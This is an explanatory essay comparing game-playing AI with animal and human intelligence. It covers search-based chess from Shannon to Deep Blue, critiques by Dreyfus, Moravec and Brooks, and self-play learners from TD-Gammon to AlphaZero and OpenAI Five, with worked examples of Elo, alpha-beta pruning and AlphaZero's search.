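# Machine learning compared with animal and human intelligence, and the part computing power plays in game-playing programs

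## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of machines that do things for which people need intelligence. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns patterns from data or experience without a programmer specifying them. Researchers have used board games as a test bed since about 1950. In 1997 the IBM machine Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals at the East Asian board game Go, by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook with a preface from 2020, also lists breakthroughs in backgammon, draughts, poker and the video game StarCraft. People disagree about what these results show about machines compared with humans and other animals.

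### Three claims

The case against reading too much into the victories rests on three claims.

The *generality claim* is that present AI is less general than an animal. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. According to the Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun considers even the most advanced systems less capable than a laboratory rat in one important respect, understanding the physical world. LeCun and Manyika (2026) put the claim more carefully in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, where they say that current systems do not come close to animals "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan". LeCun has a stake in the claim because he founded AMI Labs, a company building a rival kind of AI.

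The *compute claim* is that success in games comes from search and learning rather than reasoning, and that search and learning improve with more computing power. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, recalls that the methods that beat Kasparov relied on "massive, deep search", to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that the strength of chess and Go programs rose closely with the computing power they used.

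The *trust claim* is that skill at games is therefore a poor guide to how a system behaves in an open environment. An open environment, such as a street or an office, has no fixed, fully known rules, no complete list of possible situations and no automatic score. Plaat explains why people tend to overestimate game-playing systems. When a device does something that would require a human to be very clever, they assume that the device is clever and will do as well elsewhere, because a human would.

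Each of these claims can be true or false without the others, although the word "therefore" makes them sound like a single argument. A program that could only prove theorems in one area of geometry, by careful deduction, would be far narrower than a rat, but its success would owe little to scale. If a robot became as versatile as a rat through a huge amount of trial and error, the compute claim would hold for it and the generality claim would fail. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* gives reason to expect something like that robot, since it presents search and learning as general-purpose methods and treats their heavy use of computation as an advantage.

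Whether a system can be trusted outside a game is also a separate question from how general it is. A grandmaster is as general as any other human, but a chess rating doesn't show how well the grandmaster drives. A narrow system can also work well in the open world. LeCun credits automatic emergency braking, which uses neural networks to recognize what is in front of a car, with a 40 percent reduction in frontal collisions in Europe. Such a system has almost no generality, but it earned trust through its record on roads rather than a high score in a game.

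### Skill and generality

Skill is how well a system performs a given task. Generality is the range of tasks, including new ones, that it can handle or learn. Deep Blue was extremely skilled at chess but could not play draughts, which has simpler rules and is played on the same 64 squares. A rat cannot play chess but is more general, because it can forage, find its way home and learn a maze it has never seen.

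Any comparison of a game program with an animal has to specify whether it concerns the trained program or the method that produced it. Plaat points out that many of the techniques that work in chess programs also work in draughts programs, so the method behind Deep Blue had wider uses than the machine itself. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) shows the difference more clearly. Jones used AlphaZero, a DeepMind method by which a network learns a game entirely from games against itself, to train about 200 networks at Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The method stayed the same, but Jones trained separate networks for each board size, from three by three to nine by nine. A rat keeps its ability to learn for life, whereas most game programs stop learning when their makers end the training.

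The claim that machines are "less general than an animal" also has to specify the tasks, because it is too loose to test as it stands. A language model, which is a network trained to predict text and usually then trained further by trial and error, can answer questions about contract law and write software, which no rat can do. A rat would do better on a list made up mostly of climbing, foraging and hiding. LeCun argues that even human intelligence isn't general, because evolution fitted it to survival and a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. His restriction of the comparison to physical understanding and planning makes the claim easier to test.

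### How the programs choose a move

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. For a chess network, the input might be a list of numbers recording which piece stands on which square. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple further operation, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces an answer, such as an estimate of the chance of winning. Training means setting the weights. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

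Sometimes people supply the desired outputs in advance, such as labels on pictures. In reinforcement learning, the program instead acts and receives a reward that depends on the new situation. Training adjusts its behavior by trial and error to obtain more reward. In a board game the reward usually comes only at the end, so it is hard to tell which of forty moves contributed to the win or loss. LeCun describes the solution as working backward from the result. If the program rated its position highly at move 20 and then lost, training must lower that rating. Training in which the program plays against versions of itself is called self-play.

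Search means examining possible sequences of future moves before choosing one. Since a program can rarely search to the end of the game, it also needs an evaluation function, a rule or network that estimates how good a position is without looking further ahead. A simple one for chess is based on the pieces on each side, the legal moves available and control of the center. Suppose a program can play move A or move B. After A, the opponent has two replies, one leading to a position that the evaluation function scores at +3 and the other to a position at −5. After B, the replies lead to +1 and 0. A competent opponent would answer A with the reply that leads to −5, so the program plays B, whose worst outcome is 0. Choosing the move with the best worst outcome is called minimax, and classical chess programs are based on it.

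The number of possible move sequences grows exponentially as a program looks further ahead. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves and a typical Go position about 250, by Plaat's figures. Looking four single moves ahead therefore means roughly 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Two more moves take the chess figure to 1.8 billion. Programs can skip most of these sequences, but the growth is still exponential. This ties playing strength to compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations a program uses in training or while playing. With more compute, a program can look further ahead or evaluate each position more carefully, and Thompson and colleagues observe that most programs balance the two.

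Compute is easy to confuse with experience. Sample efficiency is how little experience a system needs to reach a given skill, and it is central to François Chollet's measure of intelligence. Jones's method learned to play Hex on a nine-by-nine board quickly but with low sample efficiency, which is what matters for a comparison with animals. It reached perfect play in a little under three hours on one graphics card, but the training runs on that board were allowed about two billion samples. A person who looked at one position per second, day and night, would need more than sixty years to get through that many.

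The trust claim also involves distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in a system's training and those in which it is used. A new rule for how knights move would be a distribution shift for a chess network. LeCun sees the same problem in language models. He says experts can supply answers to the common questions, but there is always a long tail of others, on which a system that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid". This is a critic's impression, and he gives no failure rate.

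### Measuring skill: the Elo rating

Comparisons of game programs mostly use the Elo rating, a number for playing strength devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

When a player rated 2000 faces one rated 1800, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. Over a hundred games that player can expect 76 points, perhaps from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives the same 0.76 in its official conversion table. *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (2026) explains that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

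After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and the expected score, multiplied by a constant. FIDE sets this constant at 20 for most established players rated below 2400. The 2000-rated player in the example would gain about 5 points by winning and lose about 15 by losing.

The rating scale is relative, which matters for any argument about machines. A rating only places a player among its opponents, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating would leave every prediction the same. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, found an example in 3.9 million human tournament games. After much stronger chess software became freely available in the fall of 2020, the share of draws rose from about 24 to 28 percent, a pattern typical of better players, while the distribution of ratings hardly changed. They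 could not observe who used the software, but the result is what one would expect if players improved more or less together.

The scale also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. Jones gives the counterexample of rock-paper-scissors, where ratings carry no information. In principle, a program could beat every champion but lose to a mediocre opponent with an odd style, and its rating would not show this weakness.

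### What makes a game convenient for a machine

Games suit computers for four reasons: fixed rules, an exact simulator, a clear score and unlimited cheap trials.

A game's rules define every possible move. Because they are fixed, a computer can work out exactly what follows from any move, so the tenth step of a search is as accurate as the first. When a robot predicts how a stack of plates will topple, its errors accumulate. Games also have unambiguous scores. Plaat contrasts them with preparing a meal, performing a dance or falling in love, where the goals and rules are mostly implicit. Programs can also play games quickly, and losing does no damage. Jones's networks played about 700 million matches just to establish their ratings, at around a thousand per second on each graphics card.

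Games with hidden information keep these advantages. Poker conceals the opponents' cards and StarCraft conceals much of the map, yet a computer can still simulate both exactly and run them as often as its owner can afford. Outside games, a computer can also score its own attempts when it can run a program or check a mathematical proof, as LeCun notes, but a person has to judge most other answers. A task can have some of the four features without the others, and which ones it lacks may matter more than whether it is called a game.

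### Two senses of "reasoning"

The compute claim contrasts search and learning with reasoning, and the contrast is only as clear as the meaning given to "reasoning". In the older, logic-based tradition of AI that Plaat describes, reasoning means drawing conclusions from facts and assumptions about the world. Others use the word for slow, deliberate thought as opposed to intuition. Two senses are well suited to testing in games. One is planning ahead, or working out what would follow from an action before taking it, and the other is working out the rules of something new. *From language models to world models*, by the French data protection authority CNIL, discusses research on "world models", internal models that predict what happens next, and makes a similar distinction between grasping the mechanisms of the world and envisaging its possible future states.

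If reasoning means planning ahead, the compute claim is hard to defend, because minimax does plan ahead. LeCun, a critic of current systems, describes reasoning and planning as using a world model to find actions that lead to a desired state, and a chess program does that with a perfect model of a very small world. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* goes further and calls search, learning from experience and self-play "the primitives of intelligence", which leaves no contrast to draw between search and intelligence.

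The claim about compute matters more when reasoning means working out the rules. Deep Blue never had to do this, because its programmers had supplied the rules. Jones tested a related idea in Hex by looking for a sudden jump in strength as compute increased, which might have indicated that a network had found a key insight. Strength rose smoothly instead. This supports the compute claim only weakly, because many small insights would also produce a smooth curve, and Jones cautions that the smoothness may be specific to Hex and its simple rules. A more direct test would give a player an unfamiliar game without instructions and count the actions it takes to work out what the game is.

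## Chess programs built on search, 1950 to 1997

### Shannon's two designs

When very few general-purpose computers existed, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out how one could play chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he granted that the question might have no practical importance, but hoped the answer would help with harder problems such as translation and logical deduction.

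In principle, a computer could play chess perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. One move by each side then gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10^120. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

A practical program therefore relies on an evaluation function to score positions. In Shannon's example, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point, and each legal move adds a tenth. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White is a knight ahead but has two more isolated pawns than Black and five fewer legal moves, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.5, or +1.5. Shannon called the numbers rough estimates.

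Shannon then described two ways of using such a function. A *type A* program examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth and picks a move by minimax. He expected it to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side meant evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a million positions a second. The program could also stop in the middle of an exchange. If the last move it examined was the capture of a queen, it would score the position as a queen ahead, although the opponent was about to recapture.

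A *type B* program examines only moves that look promising, such as checks and captures, and follows forcing lines until the position is quiet. This approach was modeled on how human masters play. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to think aloud while choosing a move, and in one experiment the master considered only 44 positions.

Shannon favored type B. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, it remained the more popular design until the 1970s, when faster processors and better search algorithms made type A programs stronger. Shannon's paper gives much of the reason. A type B program needs a rule for deciding which moves are plausible, and that rule may reject a winning move because it seems to give a piece away. Shannon noted that a person can grasp a general principle from one or two examples, but a programmer has to spell out every condition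 and exception. A type A program needs no such rule and overlooks nothing within its search depth. A faster computer improves it even if its programmers have learned nothing new about chess.

### How alpha-beta pruning works

The better algorithm was alpha-beta pruning, which finds the same move as minimax but skips positions that cannot affect the choice. In the example below, a program has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The worst outcome for each move is the same as in one of Shannon's examples.

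| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's replies | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | +5, +1, +3 | +1 |
| B | −7, 0, +2 | −7 |
| C | +4, −6, +2 | −6 |

Minimax evaluates all nine positions and plays A. Alpha-beta works through the table like this:

1. It evaluates all three replies to A. The program can now be sure of at least +1.
2. It evaluates the first reply to B and gets −7. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth −7 at most. The other two replies can't make B better than A, and the program skips them.
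3. It evaluates the first reply to C and gets +4, which settles nothing. The second reply gives −6, so C is also worse than A, and the program skips the third.

The program has evaluated six positions and still plays A. In a deeper tree it tracks two numbers, alpha and beta, which give the method its name. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to. The program abandons a line as soon as the score shows that one side would avoid it.

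The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had evaluated the −6 reply to C first, it would have needed only five evaluations. If it had started with B, then C and then A, it would have had to evaluate all nine positions. Good programs therefore try to guess the best move before they search.

For a tree with b moves in every position and a depth of n half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side), the smallest possible number of final positions is

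b^⌈n/2⌉ + b^⌊n/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding n/2 up and down. The Chessprogramming wiki credits this result to Michael Levin in 1961. For the table above it gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. The exponent falls by half because the program needs only one good answer to each bad move, so the tree branches fully at only about every other half-move.

With 35 moves per position, the difference is enormous. The times below assume 200 million positions a second, which was Deep Blue's average speed.

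| Half-moves | Positions without pruning | Time | Positions with ideal pruning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 3.1 hours | 3.0 million | 0.015 seconds |
| 9 | 79 trillion | 4.6 days | 54 million | 0.27 seconds |
| 10 | 2,760 trillion | 160 days | 105 million | 0.53 seconds |

Without pruning, each further half-move multiplies the work by 35. With ideal pruning, the ninth half-move multiplies it by 18 and the tenth by a little under 2, an average of about six. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore search almost four half-moves further ahead with ideal pruning, but almost two without it. Real programs fall between these limits because no program always examines the best move first.

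### Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that from early on he wanted to see what would happen if a machine of the class of Belle, an earlier chess computer, ran about a thousand times faster. The Deep Blue of 1997 was an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes, each of which had 16 of Hsu's custom chess chips. The 480 chips supplied most of its computing power. Each could generate moves, evaluate positions and run an alpha-beta search.

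Deep Blue's designers ranked speed below the amount of chess knowledge they could fit in the 1997 chip. They tried to include every evaluation term in the chess books, and added others to deal with known weaknesses of computer players. The chip recognized roughly 8,000 patterns, and the team set most of their values by hand. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) listed this complex evaluation function among the reasons for Deep Blue's success, along with a database of grandmaster games and a strong emphasis on search extensions. An extension searches a promising or forcing line beyond the normal depth, much as Shannon had proposed for type B programs. Deep Blue was a type A program with some of type B's selectivity, and its knowledge of chess came from people.

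Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion under normal tournament time limits. Kasparov then won three games and drew two, taking the match 4–2. IBM's team heavily revised the chip for a rematch in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth for a final score of 3½–2½. A one-point margin over six games can't establish which of the two was stronger, and IBM declined another match.

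### Whether brute force counts as thinking

Kasparov took both sides of the argument over whether Deep Blue was intelligent. After the 1996 match, he wrote in *Time* magazine that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. Years later he wrote that Deep Blue had been intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, defended the machine in *The New York Times* shortly after the 1997 match. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thought about chess was like denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

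McDermott and Kasparov were using different tests. McDermott's comparison works if people recognize thinking by its result, as they do flying, while Kasparov's works if thinking has to be done in a particular way, with some understanding of what the moves are for. Shannon had foreseen this choice in 1950, when he wrote that a successful chess program would force people either to accept "a mechanized thinking" or to narrow their idea of thinking.

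He had also used the phrase "brute force" about his own design, which he compared to a beginner with tremendous energy for calculation but no experience. He still thought a program's strategy should suit the computer, which is fast and accurate but poor at recognizing patterns, rather than copy people.

Deep Blue planned ahead, but it did not work out anything about chess for itself. Shannon thought the main weakness of his proposed machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes. This was still largely true of Deep Blue 47 years later, and its engineers made the improvements.

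### Dreyfus on what people and animals do

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the best-known critic of early AI, had doubted that search would get so far. His report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), started from a 1957 forecast by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus observed that eight years later no program could play even amateur chess, and that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the one Simon helped to write.

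Dreyfus thought the trouble lay in the method. He discussed a player who, thinking aloud, notices that an enemy rook is undefended and then works through ways of attacking it. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the attacks "counting out". He argued that zeroing in could not be rapid unconscious counting, because a player whose unconscious mind could search thousands of lines well enough to find the rook would have no reason to switch to slow conscious search just when the position got interesting. He believed that cues from all over the board draw a player's attention without the player considering each one.

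He argued that a digital computer must process a piece of information explicitly or not use it at all. It could therefore only count out lines of play one by one, and games like chess and Go would have too many. He expected real progress on such games to require a different kind of computer, though he accepted that a person who zeroed in and a machine that counted out would make a formidable team.

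*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) was a harsh reply to Dreyfus from MIT's AI researchers. In it, Seymour Papert describes how he arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt. The program beat Dreyfus soundly, and he protested that he had only described the programs of 1965. Papert's more serious objection was that Dreyfus treated computer chess as a yes-or-no question and drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert also denied that people's impressions of their own thinking show how a machine must work to get the same result.

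Deep Blue proved Papert right about chess. Simon had predicted success within ten years and it took forty, but counting out moves was enough, given sufficient hardware and a good evaluation function. Dreyfus's description of human players held up better. The master De Groot studied looked at 44 positions, while Deep Blue examined about 36 billion in three minutes. A human champion who could play such a machine closely must have been doing something other than searching faster.

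In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus extended the argument to animals. He pointed out that computers handled supposedly higher faculties, such as logic, brilliantly, but had not mastered "the sort of intelligence which we share with animals", such as recognizing patterns. Simon had conceded that flexible senses and limbs would be much harder to automate than a flexible central nervous system, but he regarded these as separate jobs. Dreyfus asked what would follow if the work of the nervous system depended on the body.

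Dreyfus gave the example of a person who reaches for water and gets a mouthful of milk. The person tastes neither at first, because the expectation gives the sensation its meaning. They can tell whether the milk is fresh or sour only after guessing that it is milk. Dreyfus argued that such loose expectations of the whole depend on moving about and handling things, and that a computer would have to build the whole from separate, fully specified details. A robot with wheels and an arm would have the same problem if the same kind of program controlled it.

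The strongest version of this claim has failed. Dreyfus thought further progress toward a machine that could type out whatever anyone said to it was unlikely, but dictation software now does this on digital computers without bodies. His weaker claim, that programmers could not capture perception in explicit lists of features, has held up well, since the software that succeeded learned from examples. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, the AI historian Daniel Crevier found some of Dreyfus's comments accurate and perceptive. Dreyfus himself claimed more in 2007, saying, "I figure I won and it's over".

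### Moravec and Brooks: why chess may be the easy part

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known statement of the contrast between chess and perception in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but had great difficulty matching a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. He argued that animals have been under evolutionary pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent. People find chess harder than seeing because they inherit very good machinery for seeing but not for chess.

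Moravec was more optimistic than Dreyfus. He thought robots needed much more computing power, and he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, argued more radically that researchers should begin with simple creatures that act in the real world. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he noted that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language, expert knowledge and reason must be "rather simple" once a creature can move around and sense a changing world well enough to survive. His physical grounding hypothesis held that an intelligent system must connect to the world through sensors and motors, and that it needs few internal descriptions because "the world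 is its own best model".

His laboratory's robot Herbert, for example, wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. No central program gave it a plan, and its separate behaviors sent each other no messages. One behavior lined the robot up with a can. When the wheels stopped, another started moving the arm, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Because the robot didn't rely on predicting what would happen next, a person could hand it a can.

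Brooks answered several objections himself. One was that his evolutionary timetable could support the opposite conclusion. If progress sped up once evolution had produced symbols, then symbols might be the key invention, and researchers could start with them. He replied that robots built on symbolic reasoning performed worse than his. That was evidence about the robots of 1990, but it did not resolve the ambiguity in the timetable. The time evolution took to produce an ability is a doubtful measure of how hard that ability is to engineer, since natural selection was not directed at producing chess players.

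Others told Brooks that a small change to the surroundings would make his robots do the wrong thing. He considered such cases unlikely in practice and thought that handling them would make a robot more complicated and less robust. That reasoning suits a robot that collects soda cans, but not a car, where a rare failure can kill someone.

The most common complaint about Rodney Brooks's robots was that they could not do some more advanced task. "Elephants Don't Play Chess" replies that nobody should dismiss an elephant's intelligence because it doesn't play chess, just as nobody complains that a medical program can't climb mountains. Brooks admitted that he could only hope his robots, which coped with messy settings, would progress to harder tasks, just as traditional AI researchers could only hope the sophisticated reasoning they had shown in impoverished settings would carry over to messy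 ones. He did not yet know how to make more than about a dozen behaviors work together.

Brooks's approach has had practical success. He later founded several robotics companies, including iRobot, whose vacuum cleaners work in millions of homes. His interest in bodies is also popular again. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes him as writing that the term "embodied AI" is "having its moment in the sun right now".

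The strict form of the hypothesis has held up less well. Brooks wrote in 1990 that typed input and output were no longer of interest, yet language models learned to write software and answer legal questions mainly from text. A defender could say that the models' grounding comes from the people who wrote the text, who all had bodies, but the models still did not have to acquire an animal's abilities first.

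Moravec's observation about perception and physical action has held up better, although perception has proved the easier of the two for machines. Neural networks now recognize speech and detect the car in front, but LeCun still ranks machines below a rat at acting in the physical world.

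## Programs that learned by playing themselves, 1992 to 2019

### TD-Gammon

Deep Blue's evaluation function came from people. Five years before the New York match, another IBM researcher, Gerald Tesauro, had already trained a neural network to evaluate backgammon positions using the outcomes of its games against itself (*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, 1992). The program, TD-Gammon, used a learning algorithm by Richard Sutton, who much later wrote *The Bitter Lesson*.

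TD-Gammon's network took a description of the board and returned an estimate of the chance of winning. The program tried each legal move and played the one that led to the best estimate. Training relied on estimates tending to improve as a game goes on. If the network put the chance of winning at 0.60 in one position and at 0.50 a turn later, training adjusted the weights to lower the first estimate slightly, toward 0.50. At the end of the game, the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) replaced the later estimate. Over many games, the results came to influence the estimates for earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening.

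Tesauro's *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* reports that the network reached a strong intermediate level when given only a raw description of the board. It came close to the best humans only after Tesauro added hand-crafted features to its input. The trade news site Tech Monitor reported that the program ran on an IBM workstation. It stopped improving after about 1.5 million games, according to the encyclopedia article *TD Gammon*. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, roughly an eighth as many.

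The same idea did less well at chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) mentions NeuroChess in its review of earlier work. NeuroChess used a learned evaluation function and won only 13 percent of its games against a conventional opponent. Giraffe, from 2015, reached about the level of an international master, far below the best programs. Neural networks are slow to run, so chess programs with handwritten evaluation functions could search many more positions in the same time.

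### DQN

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, short for deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen. It uses the last few frames to estimate the total reward that will follow each joystick action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one so that it also learns the results of other actions.

Training compares each estimate with a slightly better-informed one. Suppose an action earns 1 point and the network rates the best action on the next screen at 20. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1 percent, the new target for the first action is 1 + 0.99 × 20, or 20.8. The program also stores past experiences and trains on random samples of them, so it doesn't learn only from the current screen.

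DeepMind trained a separate DQN network for each of 49 games, using the same method and settings for all of them. Each network got about 38 days' worth of play, while the professional human tester practiced each game for about two hours. DQN scored at least three quarters as well as the tester on 29 of the games. It scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to get through a long series of ladders, ropes and jumps before earning any points, so random joystick movements almost never produced a reward to learn from.

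### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The approach behind Deep Blue had failed at Go. Plaat writes that the game is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for evaluating positions, so programs had to learn this knowledge instead. By then the better Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the moves that look most promising so far.

AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games, and then improved it through self-play. A second network learned to estimate who would win. The search used the move-prediction network to decide which moves to examine and the second network to help judge the resulting positions.

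In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It used a single network and began by playing random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on four tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for neural networks, while the older version had used 48.

### How AlphaZero works

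AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues applied it to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. They trained a separate network for each game but kept nearly all the settings the same.

For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability, p, which predicts how much a search would favor it. These probabilities provide a good rule for deciding which moves are plausible, something Shannon's type B program lacked. The network also outputs a single number, v, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. This number serves the same purpose as Deep Blue's evaluation function.

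A search consists of many simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. At every step it takes the move *a* with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value from earlier simulations that played move a. P(a) is the probability the network gives that move, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The formula comes from AlphaGo Zero, whose search AlphaZero kept with few changes.

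The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries a move, so further visits depend more on the move's results. In this example, c is 1 and N, the number of simulations so far, is 100, so √N is 10.

| Move | Average value Q | Probability P | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
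| A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 30 | 5/31 = 0.16 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 60 | 3/61 = 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10 | 2/11 = 0.18 | 0.28 |

The next simulation tries C because the search has rarely tried it and its results so far are respectable, even though the network gave it the lowest probability and B has the best average. The simulation then uses the same formula to choose a reply from the opponent's point of view, and continues until it reaches a new position. Suppose the network evaluates that position at −0.45 for the program. C's average drops to (10 × 0.10 − 0.45)/11, or 0.05, and its score falls to 0.22, so the following simulation tries B.

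The search visits a move more often if the move still looks good as the program looks further ahead. In this example, the final shares of visits would be 0.30 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.11 for C. The network alone had rated A highest, but B received the most visits in the search. In a match AlphaZero plays the most visited move. In training it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, and the search adds some noise to the network's probabilities so that it also tries unusual moves.

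Each position from a finished game then becomes a training example. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k × (sum of the squared weights)

Here z is the result of the game and π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a. If the network predicted a value of 0.2 and the program won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term measures how badly the network's probabilities match the search. It is 1.10 in the example, and would be 0.91 if the network had given exactly the search's shares of 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11. The last term, in which k is a small constant, discourages very large weights.

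The search combines the network's estimates with looking ahead, so it usually produces better move probabilities than the network does alone. Training then brings the network's probabilities closer to those from the search. The improved network gives the next search better initial guesses and more accurate evaluations of positions, so the search produces still better probabilities for the network to learn from. The loop also depends on the rules of the game, which determine who has won. Whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game, it uses the true result instead of the network's estimate.

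### What AlphaZero achieved

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training |
| Result of 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs in the tradition of Deep Blue. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks. One TPU would have needed about five years to generate the chess games alone.

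In the matches, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search arguably more "human-like" and note that Shannon had proposed something similar. AlphaZero was, in effect, a type B program that had learned for itself which moves to consider. These speeds understate how much computation it used, because one evaluation by its large network takes far more arithmetic than one by Stockfish's handwritten function. AlphaZero also had four TPUs, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions.

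Silver and colleagues suggest why this search worked with a neural network when alpha-beta had not. A network sometimes makes a large error in evaluating a position. Alpha-beta chooses the move whose worst outcome is best, so a single wrong evaluation can pass all the way up the tree and determine the choice. AlphaZero averages many evaluations, so the errors tend to cancel out.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft

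Video games such as Dota 2 and StarCraft II are harder for programs than board games in some ways. Players act at the same time, see only part of the map, and have a huge number of possible actions. The two programs that reached professional level at these games in 2019 used neural networks to choose each action directly from what was happening in the game, without searching future positions.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that copies of the same network controlled all five heroes on a team. A game lasted about 45 minutes and required some 20,000 decisions. Besides the reward for winning, the program received smaller rewards for actions such as collecting resources. The researchers chose these smaller rewards using their knowledge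 of Dota. The program played 80 percent of its games against its current version and the rest against older versions.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, in two straight games. It then played 7,257 games against the public and lost 42. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games that counted as wins, though Berner and colleagues note that people often quit when they are losing.

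Training took ten months and 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10^22 operations. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day. OpenAI (2019) estimated that the program gained about 45,000 years of playing experience. The company found that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale", although it had expected to need new algorithms that could plan at several levels.

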